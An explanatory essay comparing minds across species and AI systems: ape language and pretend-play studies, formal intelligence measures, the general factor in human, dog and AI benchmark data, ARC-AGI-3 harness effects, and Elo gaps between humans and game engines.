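The most famous ape in this research is Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980. He grew up with other bonobos but also spent a lot of time with people. He communicated using a board with 395 abstract symbols, each standing for an English word (*Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*). He picked up his first symbols by watching, without formal lessons (*Animals as Communication Partners*). He could also match spoken words to symbols and photographs.

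Kanzi, a bonobo, could follow unusual spoken requests, such as one to put the soap in the refrigerator. In the best-known test, the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her team gave several hundred spoken requests to Kanzi and to a two-year-old girl, and Kanzi did slightly better. The team included strange requests so that neither could rely on habit. Some of these can be understood without grammar. Only the soap can go inside the refrigerator, so anyone who knows the two nouns and the verb can work out what to do.

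The girl was also still early in her development when she was compared with Kanzi. A two-year-old child and an adult bonobo may be about equally good at carrying out requests, but a few years later the child can tell a story or ask why the soap has to go in the refrigerator. Kanzi, at 40, was still using a board with fewer than 400 symbols.

Kanzi may have understood more than his use of the board suggested. In *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, he kept track of who was where when at least two people were out of sight. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, then tested whether he could follow a game of make-believe. An experimenter pretended to pour juice between empty containers, and Kanzi had to point to where the "juice" was. In another version, the experimenter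 pretended to put a grape in each of two jars and then to empty one. Kanzi chose the jar that still had its imaginary grape in 31 of 45 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). Guessing would produce a score at least that high less than 1% of the time. Kanzi got no reward for correct choices in these trials.

To follow the game, Kanzi had to keep both an empty jar and a jar with a grape in it in mind without confusing them. The animal cognition specialist Antonio Osuna Mascaró told Science Media Centre Spain (2026) that this was some of the clearest experimental evidence of such an ability in another species. The psychologist Paul Harris said in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that it would be a big leap to compare Kanzi with two-year-olds, who routinely invent pretend games, whereas Kanzi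 had only followed other people's.

Apes may sometimes invent pretend objects too. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* recounts how Viki, a chimpanzee raised by people, pulled an imaginary toy by an imaginary string and pretended it had caught on the furniture. This is only an anecdote, and the experimental evidence comes from a single ape, Kanzi, who had a very unusual upbringing. He died in March 2025, so nobody can repeat the tests with him. The researchers hope to try similar tests on apes without his training, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026).

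### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tasks to just over a hundred chimpanzees, about thirty orangutans and just over a hundred children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or watching a demonstration to learn how to open a tube.

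*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes children and chimpanzees as performing very similarly on the physical tasks, with children far ahead of both apes on the social ones. The children's advantage was especially large in learning from a demonstration. If children simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these develop early.

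The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, though, so the test compared nearly grown apes with toddlers. Similar scores at those ages don't show that the two species end up with similar abilities. A ten-year-old child would have found the physical tasks trivial.

The tasks may also have been too coarse to detect some differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were surprisingly close to those of the apes. Apes may be no better than monkeys at this kind of thinking. But if apes are better and the tasks failed to show it, the tasks could also have missed differences between apes and children.

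### What culture adds

Herrmann's results fit the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance less to individual brainpower than to culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation learns from the last and adds to. As evidence, Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent than the locals, but they hadn't inherited the methods for finding and preparing food there.

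A simple model shows why learning from others matters. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If half survives, the stock levels off at 20 techniques, because each generation then loses as many as it invents. If 90 per cent survives, the stock levels off at 100, and if 99 per cent survives, at 1,000. So two equally inventive species could end up with very different cultures because one was better at copying.

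Apes can learn from demonstrations. *Experimental investigation of orangutans’ lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours* describes how a young captive orangutan, Abang, learned to cut a rope with a sharp stone to get into a box of food. He needed nine demonstrations, and a keeper guided his hand at least once. But *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* suggests that apes pay attention mainly to what a tool achieves, while children also copy how the other person uses it. Copying the method is important when the reason for a step isn't obvious. For example, someone who prepares a poisonous root but skips the soaking because it seems pointless may die from eating it.

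If Henrich is right, our lead over apes may be poor evidence of how far one mind can be above another. Most of that lead would come from accumulated knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone, and a child can learn a useful share of it by about age twenty. A superintelligence might likewise be ahead of us mostly because it had accumulated more knowledge, at least some of which it could teach us.

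Apes don't acquire human culture even when people raise them in it. Viki grew up in a human home, and Kanzi spent four decades around people who talked to him. They learned words, games and household routines, but neither learned to read a newspaper or do long division. Culture can explain why people today know more than people did 50,000 years ago, but something about the child's brain must explain why a child can learn from a school and a chimpanzee in the same classroom can't.

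Supporters of the cultural view can accept this, because they don't treat culture and brains as separate. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. People may have needed bigger brains to outwit their rivals, or to store and use what they learned from others. Research on orangutans gives some support to the second explanation. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared two species in zoos and found that the more sociable one was better at solving problems. That species was also more cautious and less rough with objects, so temperament may explain some of the difference.

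The relevant question for superintelligence is therefore how general our ability to learn from others is. A child from anywhere in the world can grow up in any human society and learn its language and skills, which suggests the ability is very flexible. But this evidence, like Deutsch's from history, covers only what people have managed to learn, and a superintelligence's knowledge might go beyond that.

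### Where understanding runs out

People and animals communicate best about things that both can see or want. Dogs respond to words about food, play and going outside. A shepherd and a sheepdog can work together all day with a handful of commands, and the dog doesn't need to know the price of wool to do its job. Communication fails when a subject, such as a mortgage, depends on things the animal cannot think about.

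It's less clear whether understanding fades gradually or stops suddenly. Dogs' ability to learn names looks almost all-or-nothing. The ethologist Claudia Fugazza told the American Kennel Club that she had wanted to study dogs that knew only three to five names but couldn't find any, because a dog that learns a few can quickly learn hundreds. The division may be less sharp than that, since one of the 41 gifted dogs knew only five names and some ordinary dogs seem to know a little. Memory fades more gradually, as Chaser's results after ten minutes and after a day show.

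Apes have simple versions of several abilities that people need to understand a mortgage. Kanzi, a bonobo, could think about a grape that wasn't there. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that seem to expect others to act on false beliefs, and that build their night nests in the direction of the tree where they plan to eat in the morning. A mortgage also involves absent things, other people's beliefs and the future, but it combines them in a 25-year promise, which no ape has come close to understanding.

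A small improvement in each ability can greatly improve the overall result. Suppose understanding an agreement takes ten steps, and a mind has an independent 50 per cent chance of grasping each one. It will grasp all ten about once in a thousand attempts, which looks like complete failure. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. So a weaker mind that seems unable to understand agreements may just be slightly too unreliable at every step, rather than lacking some special ability.

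People could fail to follow a superintelligence for the same reason. Someone who grasps nine steps out of ten would follow a ten-step plan about a third of the time, but a hundred-step plan only about once in 38,000 attempts. Unlike a dog, they could write down the step that confused them and ask about it.

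## What formal measures and test scores say about a single scale

Researchers can compare a dog, a bonobo and a child on one test, such as fetching an object by name. To say how far above people a superintelligence would be, they would need a way to compare minds overall. Some computer scientists have tried to define intelligence mathematically, so that anything that can act would get a score. Psychologists, and more recently AI researchers, have started from test results and calculated how well a single number accounts for them.

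### A score for every possible agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, so a dog, a person and a program all count. An environment, such as a game, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because not every agent understands language, and they remark that even for a dog or a cat, "direct explanation is not very effective".

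Their formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment *μ*, and it is never more than 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate. Because there are infinitely many of these, they can't all count equally, so each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

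Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a complicated polynomial that also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that an environment's weight doesn't depend on how often anyone encounters it or how much is at stake.

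A toy example of the formula uses two environments, both games of 100 rounds in which the agent presses left or right and earns 0.01 for each correct press. In the steady game, left is always correct. In the alternating game, left is correct in odd rounds and right in even rounds. If the shortest program is 3 bits long for the steady game and 5 bits long for the alternating game, the games' weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

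One agent always presses left and another alternates, starting with left. A third agent, the learner, presses left twice. If the second press earns nothing, the learner must be playing the game that rewards alternating, so it makes no more mistakes.

| Agent | Reward in steady game | Reward in alternating game | Score with programs of 3 and 5 bits | Score with programs of 9 and 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
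| Always left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1406 | 0.0645 |
| Always alternates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0938 | 0.1260 |
| Learner | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1559 | 0.1257 |

When the programs are 3 and 5 bits long, the learner ranks first, as it should. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because it can only play chess. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought the highest rewards so far, and a dog would presumably score higher than Deep Blue too.

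Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that a practical test is not straightforward to build. The score also can't exceed 1, so if a person scored above 0.01, nothing could score a hundred times as much. Chalmers's suggested definition of superintelligence, a hundred times human intelligence, might therefore be impossible to meet on this scale.

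### Why the ranking depends on a programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, the reference machine that runs it. They note that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, because one can put a translator in front of the program, and they expect that number to be small for reasonable machines. But even a few bits can matter, since a six-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 64.

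The last column of the table shows the effect. In this language the alternating game needs 3 bits and the steady game needs 9, perhaps because the language has a short command for switching but no convenient one for repeating. The agent that always alternates now beats the learner, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this problem has no limit. Their result undermines a measure that Hutter helped to invent. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed rule, such as never doing anything. Once the agent breaks the rule, it never gets any more reward. Some reference machines give this environment nearly all the weight, so an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes. Other machines push the score of AIXI almost to zero, although this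 theoretical agent of Hutter's gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, and most people would agree, but nobody has a good definition of a natural one. Researchers could require a machine whose programs are easy to translate into those of some standard machine, but then they would have to choose the standard. Any sensible choice would probably rank a person above a clam. For closer comparisons, choosing the machine is much like choosing the weights for a set of tasks, and the mathematics doesn't remove the need to choose.

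Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, someone could design an environment that rewards the first one's behavior and punishes the second forever. For example, a game could reward a dog for barking at the start and permanently penalize a superintelligence that stayed silent. So when people say one mind is at least as good as another at everything, they have to mean everything on some list of tasks that matter.

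### Skill and the speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from the practice. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a system that can hardly generalise could still become highly skilled with enough built-in knowledge or training.

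The two definitions can rank the same systems differently. Suppose one program wins a card game 90 per cent of the time against a certain opponent after playing ten million hands, while another wins 70 per cent of the time after playing 200. The first program scores higher on Legg and Hutter's formula because it earns more reward. If both started with the same knowledge, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. In an extreme case, Leike and Hutter note, a program can come close to the top score on the universal measure just by storing the best action for every situation it could meet in the early rounds. Such a program has learned nothing and would get little credit under Chollet's definition.

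Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's sometimes agree, because a slow learner in one of Legg and Hutter's environments loses rewards while it is still working out the rules. The bigger difference is that Chollet doesn't offer a scale for all minds. He thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with people on tasks that require similar starting knowledge. That comparison would leave out a dog's talent for learning new smells. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that tests based on Chollet's definition may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

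Neither definition measures how well one mind can follow another's explanations. A system that needs a hundredth as much practice as a person would score far higher than a person on Chollet's measure, but its *R*, the set of thoughts it could reach with unlimited time, might be the same as ours.

### How psychologists find a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor (*g*) in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. One common way to identify such a factor is to put all the test scores on the same scale and find the weighted sum that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and researchers report how much of the total variation it accounts for.

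If every pair of *n* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance in standardised scores. With ten uncorrelated tests, that share is 10 per cent, because each test varies on its own. With a correlation of 0.4, it is 46 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent for people. It also reports that general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and that *g* strongly predicts success at school and at work.

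None of this proves that one ability lies behind the scores. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that something in the brain causes it. In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a rival explanation called mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more arithmetic from the textbook, and knowing arithmetic makes it easier to read about science.

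Simple algebra shows that skills can become correlated just by strengthening each other. Suppose children's talents for reading and arithmetic, *a* and *b*, are unrelated but vary equally, and skill in each subject adds a quarter of its level to the other. Then reading = *a* + ¼ arithmetic and arithmetic = *b* + ¼ reading. Solving these equations gives a correlation of about 0.47 between the two skills. A psychologist who tested the children would find a general factor, even though no child started with any general ability.

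Dogs seem to have a weaker version of the pattern. In 2016 Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams reported tests of 68 border collies, which had to find their way round barriers, follow a pointing hand and choose the larger of two amounts of food. Dogs that got round the barriers quickly also tended to choose well. The general factor explained 17 per cent of the variation, though the tests were short and few, so that figure may reflect the testing as much as the dogs.

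The study compares dogs with other dogs, which is the main reason a general factor can't show much about intelligence gaps. A factor describes only how the tested individuals differ. No border collie understands debt, so this inability creates no differences in their scores. If all people shared some limit on what they could understand, a century of IQ testing would not have revealed it.

### One number for AI models

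Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known single score for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A June 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because few models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks and the older benchmarks have become too easy.

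Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, then found the values that best fitted this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39 per cent on the first and 25 per cent on the second. A model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared on the index, as long as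 results from other models link their benchmarks.

The formula fits equally well if someone shifts or stretches the whole scale, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index's zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, but its distances mean more than those in a simple ranking. On the benchmark with a slope of 0.08, ten more points always multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2. On the steeper one, they multiply the odds by about 8. A different S-shaped curve might fit the data nearly as well and give different distances. Epoch also fits the index to AI models, so it doesn't measure how far any of them is from a person or a dog.

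The formula also predicts that, of any two models with different scores, one should dominate the other. All the slopes are positive, so apart from random noise, the model with the higher index should do better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do. Their predictions were still fairly good, accounting on average for 71 per cent of the variation in benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while on a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

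The leading models of November 2026 show the same problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. At the end of that month, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported rankings from Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Gemini was first overall and Claude eighth, but for building web pages Claude was first and Gemini fourth. Votes measure what users like as well as what models can do, so they don't prove that either model is more capable, but they make it hard to say which is ahead without naming a task.

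Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better at mathematics than one would expect from its other results. Epoch adjusts these indices to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

### How much one factor explains in AI

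Early studies reached different conclusions about whether AI models have a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study that found several factors among 29 models, the largest of which was comprehension. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer says covered 591 models, found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variation.

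Later analyses also find one large factor, but the share of variation it explains differs widely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it explained about half the variation in the data behind the index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for ten widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found 81.5 per cent across six kinds of creative task, and Krakauer found 90 per cent on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science.

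| Analysis | Number tested | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical range | Many studies | 40–60% |
| Arden and Adams | 68 border collies | 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 AI models | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 AI models | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 AI models | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 AI models | 90% |

The percentages in this table depend heavily on who takes the tests, so they are weak evidence that AI models have more general intelligence than people do. Shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds alone. Age also affects the correlations between AI models' scores, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation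 of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, and warned that correlations tend to be higher when the benchmarks cover models with a wide range of release dates.

Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by analysing models from different periods separately. On four benchmarks, the largest factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. He suggests that models began to specialise when developers started training them to reason at length. The later group contained only four models, so their scores could vary in at most three independent ways, and the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

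The age effect weakens the case for a single underlying ability, but a new model that beats an old one on every test still dominates it, whatever caused the improvement.

Epoch also found a possible second factor, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Claude, so Epoch called the factor "Claudiness". It seems to reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division of the mind.

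Epoch describes two possible reasons why the general factor is so large. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that increases it improves them at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The second factor is weak evidence for the contingent world, and so is developers' spending on training data for particular industries. Developers in a contingent world could still build a system that was better than people at nearly everything, but they would have to improve each ability separately.

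### The scores behind an average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) measures how uneven the abilities of two AI models are. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten areas, each worth up to 10 points, following a theory of human abilities that many IQ tests use. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

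GPT-5 scored 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 in the ten areas. It scored 10 in both reading and writing and mathematics, but 0 in storing new long-term memories, so a person with this profile would write extremely well but remember nothing from the day before.

The total depends on the kind of average as well as the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares averages that penalise weak areas to different degrees. GPT-5 scores 5.7 out of 10 on an ordinary average. It scores zero on a geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, because at least one of its scores is zero. The ordinary average is useful when someone else can do the tasks the system does badly, and the geometric average when the system must do the whole job alone.

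Hendrycks and colleagues also chose which areas to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities. Their list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, where a dog would have the best chance of outscoring a person.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI has released better models since GPT-5, and their results show how quickly a weakness can disappear. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games based on Chollet's idea of intelligence. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. On ARC Prize's standard set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. In September 2026,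 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same set-up and 99.9 per cent on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two harnesses are the software set-ups that connect the model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's own tools to preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and to summarise long games. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 96.7 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting with OpenAI's tools, compared with 62.7 per cent at its highest setting without them.

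OpenAI had already found a similar effect with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on those games, because players lose points for taking more actions than the human baseline. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses.

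Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and Astra could not do this under the standard harness. The higher score seems more relevant to judging how far AI might get ahead of people, because anyone using the system for serious work would give it the best tools available.

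The number of actions is especially relevant to Chollet's definition because it reflects how much experience a player needed. With OpenAI's tools and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. The result doesn't settle how efficiently Astra learns in general, since few people outside OpenAI know how much practice it had on similar puzzles. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

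### What would settle the matter

A general factor is most convincing when it predicts results on tests that weren't used to find it. Ho and colleagues tried this with time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Their capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scores are useful, though newer models do better on both measures, so the age effect is present here too. Because time horizons depend on how long a task takes a person, they can't measure a superintelligence's ability at tasks no person could ever finish.

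A harder test of a single factor would use a completely new kind of task and models released within a few months of one another. Researchers would estimate the task's difficulty and slope from half the models, then predict the scores of the rest from their existing index. The results would count against a single factor if models with a higher index often did worse than models with a lower one. Low scores for every model wouldn't, because the task might simply be difficult. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography*, after analysing more than 4,000 models, that rankings contain a lot of noise, so researchers would have to repeat the test many times. Epoch also points out that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are new to it.

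Even if the factor passed, it might not apply to both AI and people. A test measures the same ability in two groups only if equally able members of the two groups do equally well on it. An English vocabulary test fails this requirement because French speakers who know just as many words as English speakers would score lower. *ADELE technical blog* suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from people, as children and adults do.

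In principle, researchers could link species the way Epoch links old and new models. Some tests would suit both dogs and apes, others both apes and small children, and so on up to adults and AI. This would work only if the tests got harder in roughly the same order for everyone. But finding hidden food by smell is easy for a dog and very hard for a professor, while the reverse is true of answering a question about interest rates. No pair of scores on a single scale could fit both facts.

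Even a reliable scale wouldn't show where explanation fails, the threshold earlier called *T*, but researchers could use AI models to look for one. They could have a strong model write lessons on a certain kind of problem, give the lessons to weaker models at many levels of the index, and then test those models on new problems of the same kind. If the lessons stopped helping beyond a certain gap, whatever the subject, that would support the claim that a wide enough gap makes explanation fail. If some lessons worked across the widest gaps while others failed across small ones, the obstacle would more likely be a missing concept or skill than the size of the gap. Because people differ from language models, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with human students before drawing conclusions about people.

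## How people learn from and play against stronger systems in chess and Go

Chess programs, or engines, have been better than the best human players for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten. People study with these programs, copy them and occasionally beat them. Players in both games have ratings, so we can roughly measure how far ahead the programs are.

### The Elo formula

An Elo rating is a number that a player earns from game results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If a player's rating is *D* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is:

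*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Under the Elo formula, two players with the same rating should each score 50 per cent. A player rated 400 points below the opponent should score 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and one rated 800 points below should score 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A draw counts as half a point, so a player could score 9 per cent over a hundred games with nine wins and no draws, or with eighteen draws and no wins.

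AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and an average player's at 1,500. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in May 2014. The top engine on a Swedish rating list was rated 3,558 in July 2020, and engines have improved since then. The table also includes 2,300, the rating a player needs for the international chess federation's FIDE Master title.

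| Player | Elo rating | Expected score against the 2020 engine |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 1 point in 8 million games |
| Average player | 1,500 | 1 point in 140,000 games |
| FIDE Master | 2,300 | 1 point in 1,400 games |
| Carlsen at his peak | 2,882 | 1 point in 50 games |

The last column is calculated as if people and engines were one group of players, but engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines. If every engine's rating were 200 points too high, the error couldn't be detected from games between engines, because predicted scores depend only on the differences between ratings. Correcting that error would raise Carlsen's expected score from 2 per cent to about 6.

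Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that in Go, too, the strongest programs' ratings can only come from games between programs, since people would lose every time. No human has had a rating above 3,900, according to Beheim, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A human rated 3,900 should score about one point in 1,600 games against it. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* mentions one match that helps link the programs' ratings to human ones, in which an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11, which by the Elo formula corresponds to a lead of about 360 points.

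The best program leads the best human by nearly twice as many rating points in Go as in chess, but the difference in skill isn't necessarily twice as large, because a point doesn't mean the same thing in every game. Suppose one player wins 64 per cent of games against another, which is a lead of 100 points. If they played best-of-three matches and counted each match as a single game, the better player would win 70 per cent of them, a lead of about 150 points. The lead grows even though neither player has improved, because luck matters less in a longer contest.

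### Whether the human range is narrow

We can use Elo ratings to test, for chess only, the claim that even the most capable people are barely closer to a superintelligence than everyone else. The average player (*m*) is rated 1,500, the best human, Carlsen (*h*), 2,882, and the engine (*s*) 3,558. Carlsen is 1,382 points above the average player and only 676 below the engine, so he is about two-thirds of the way from the average player to the engine. If the engine's explanations failed for anyone rated more than 1,000 points below it, they would fail for the average player but work for Carlsen.

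In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that he had found Yudkowsky's diagram of intelligence very convincing. The diagram shows Einstein and the village idiot almost touching, and Go seemed to confirm it. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old, but only with an 11-stone head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Just six months earlier, no program was known to have beaten a professional in an even game.

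Katja Grace of AI Impacts changed his mind by looking at longer periods. The first complete chess program, from 1957, may have played at a rating of about 800. In 2006 the engine Rybka reached 2,902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Chess programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it would have had the higher rating. AI Impacts also found that Go programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range.

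AI Impacts acknowledges that the figures for the 1950s come from unreliable sources, but the later ones are better. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the Swedish rating list, which starts in 1984 with a program rated 1,631, and finds that engines passed the human level in 2005. Even going from slightly above average to world champion took engines two decades.

Alexander considered several reasons why the human range might be so wide. Grace had suggested harmful mutations. Nearly everyone carries some that make the brain work less well, so people can differ a lot even if their brains share a design, just as two cars of the same model can differ if one has a faulty engine. Another possibility was that brains aren't built for chess. Alexander imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds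 one out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it's extremely slow. Bad chess players may be doing something similar, while good ones may have found a way to use more of their brain's computing power.

Alexander also considered that Yudkowsky's diagram might be wrong. On an invented "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimpanzee, but most of the scale is inside the human range. He found it hard to believe that people could differ so much, though he had no good argument against it.

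Chess ratings don't establish anything so general. People invented chess, and they keep playing it partly because some players are so much better than others. Noughts and crosses has no world champion because any adult can learn to draw every game. Tasks that become famous contests are therefore likely to show unusually large differences between people. Ratings also measure a trained skill. Two players with similar brains can be a thousand points apart because one has studied for ten years. A wide range of ratings is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's point about brain design, although training also affects what people can follow.

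AI has crossed the human range much faster at some other tasks. AI Impacts found that image classifiers took three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. The jump in AI scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games took less than a year.

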